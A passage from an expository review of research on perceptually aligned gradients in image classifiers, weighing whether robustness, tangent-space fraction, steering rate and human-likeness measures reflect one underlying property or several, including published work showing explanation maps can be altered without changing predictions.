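Smoothness may also be part of what makes a network human-like. Wolff and colleagues found that their best blur closely matched the loss of fine detail in human vision at short viewing times. When they used a standard model of that loss as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. If blurring closed the gap between standard and robust gradients, robust networks might still resemble people more closely, but only in a way that doesn't require knowledge of object categories such as cats or dogs.

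### Alignment and robustness

Most measures of alignment depend only on the gradient's direction, while robustness near a photograph depends on its length. Suppose two classifiers each score "dog" higher than "cat" by 1 on the same photograph, and the gradients of this difference point in the same direction but have lengths 10 and 1. The decision boundary is roughly 0.1 away for the first classifier and roughly 1 away for the second. The second is therefore about ten times as robust, although both gradients have the same cosine similarity to any reference.

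Researchers have trained some networks to do well on measures of alignment, using methods such as the neural harmonizer and the reference directions of Ganz and colleagues. A good result on the same measure then mainly confirms that the training worked, so evidence for a wider property has to come from a measure not used in training.

Training can change a network's gradient maps almost arbitrarily without affecting how it classifies real photographs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives as its simplest example a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. If the bank adds taxes paid to its data, and taxes are always 0.4 × income, it can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for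 every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient for gender, income and taxes becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender seem irrelevant.

Natural images allow much more of this kind of manipulation, because the data constrain a classifier only along the image manifold and leave its gradient free in the thousands of remaining directions. Anders and colleagues proved that, for almost any choice of gradient maps, some classifier has nearly those maps and matches the original classifier on every natural image.

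They also trained such classifiers on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, changing the networks so that the gradient map of every picture showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

The altered networks still gave nearly the same answers to real pictures, so their reliance on natural features had hardly changed. Someone could presumably use the same method to give a network maps that outline the object. Human ratings and the ClickMe match would then improve, even though the network would classify photographs as before. A high steering rate would be harder to fake, because gradient ascent uses gradients at many points along a path, not just at the original photograph.

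Anders and colleagues partly remedied this by keeping only the part of the gradient inside the tangent space. Two classifiers that agree on all natural images must also agree on this part. When only these parts were kept, the original and altered networks' gradients looked similar and were less noisy than the full gradients. For CIFAR-10, estimating the tangent spaces took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

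The tangent-space fraction, by contrast, can change even when the classifier's answers on natural images do not. If the part of a gradient inside the tangent space has a length of 1 and the part outside has a length of 0.5, the fraction is 0.89. Lengthening the part outside to 10 lowers the fraction to 0.10 without changing any of those answers. It would also make the classifier easier to fool, because small unnatural changes to an image would have a large effect. The naturalness of a gradient is therefore more closely tied to robustness than the appearance of a map is.

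### One property with noisy measures

Srinivas and colleagues made the best case that a single property underlies perceptual alignment. They proposed that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, meaning they point along natural variation that carries information about the category.

This property could explain most of what researchers have observed. A gradient on the signal manifold highlights the object because the background carries no signal. Following the gradient produces recognisable images because each step is a natural change toward the target category. SmoothGrad maps look better because they are the gradients of a smoothed, more robust classifier.

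Srinivas and colleagues also had a reason to expect robust training to produce this property. In a linear classifier, a penalty on the size of the weights is also a penalty on the gradient. With this penalty, the best weights are always a weighted sum of the training images. If all the images lie in a plane, the gradient lies in that plane too, so unnatural changes perpendicular to the plane do not affect the classifier's output. Deep networks are not linear, but robust training had a similar effect on them in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

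On this view, measures disagree because each is a noisy or partial reading of the same thing, which leads to a prediction that researchers could check. If four measures share only one property and their errors are independent, the correlation between any two is the product of how strongly each reflects that property. It follows that

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}.$$

Suppose that, across many robust networks, human ratings correlated at 0.7 with the ClickMe match, the steering rate correlated at 0.7 with FID, and every other correlation was 0.3. The four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09. A single shared property would make these products equal, so it could not explain the results. Before concluding that the measures capture two properties, researchers would have to rule out the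 effect of shared methods, because human ratings and the ClickMe match both depend on how researchers process the gradient map.

### Several properties that robust training raises together

The rival position is that robust training has several effects on gradients, which researchers gave one name because they first saw them together. Adversarial training makes gradients smoother, shorter and sparser, moves them toward the tangent space, and reduces feature leakage. Each of these changes could improve a different measure.

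The best argument for this position is that experiments have changed one property largely independently of another. Anders and colleagues changed gradient maps while leaving predictions almost unchanged. Muzellec and colleagues improved a measure of faithfulness by filtering, without changing the network. On BlockMNIST, standard networks had clean maps when the digit stayed in one place, without robust training.

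In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and followed gradients until the picture produced almost the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. People then tried to name the object from 16 categories. When the activations were matched at a late stage of a standard network, people's accuracy fell to near chance, even though the network classified the pictures as it did the photographs.

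Some changes to the networks made the pictures easier to recognise without making the networks more robust. Feather and colleagues also compared two AlexNet variants that were about equally robust, and people recognised the pictures from one far more often than those from the other. Their method follows gradients toward a set of activations rather than a class score, so it is similar but not identical to gradient ascent toward a category.

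Robust networks can also be used to influence people's perception even if they don't share people's categories or make the same errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks' patterns of error still differed from people's. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, the training mixture that made hybrid networks match people best varied by benchmark.

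The properties may also respond differently to stronger robust training. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR rose with the perturbation limit on all four of their datasets. Srinivas and colleagues found that similarity to a diffusion model's score peaked and then fell as training became stronger. The two groups trained different networks over different ranges, so the curves might agree if someone computed both measures on the same models.

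If changing one property reliably changed the rest, that would be evidence against the view that the measures capture several properties. To test this, researchers could train networks to have a higher tangent-space fraction, without using human data or adversarial examples, and compare them with networks that are equally robust and have equally smooth gradients. If the steering rate, the ClickMe match and faithfulness all rose as well, a common cause would be the simplest explanation.

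The evidence so far favours the view that the measures capture several properties rather than one. Noisy measurement of a single property can explain why the measures correlate weakly, but it can't easily explain why filtering a gradient or retraining a network changes one measure without changing the classifier's answers. The signal manifold may still explain why naturalness and steering improve together under moderate adversarial training. It explains image-likeness less convincingly, because researchers can change image-likeness at will. It also explains faithfulness less convincingly, because a map can be perfectly faithful to a network that relies on the background.
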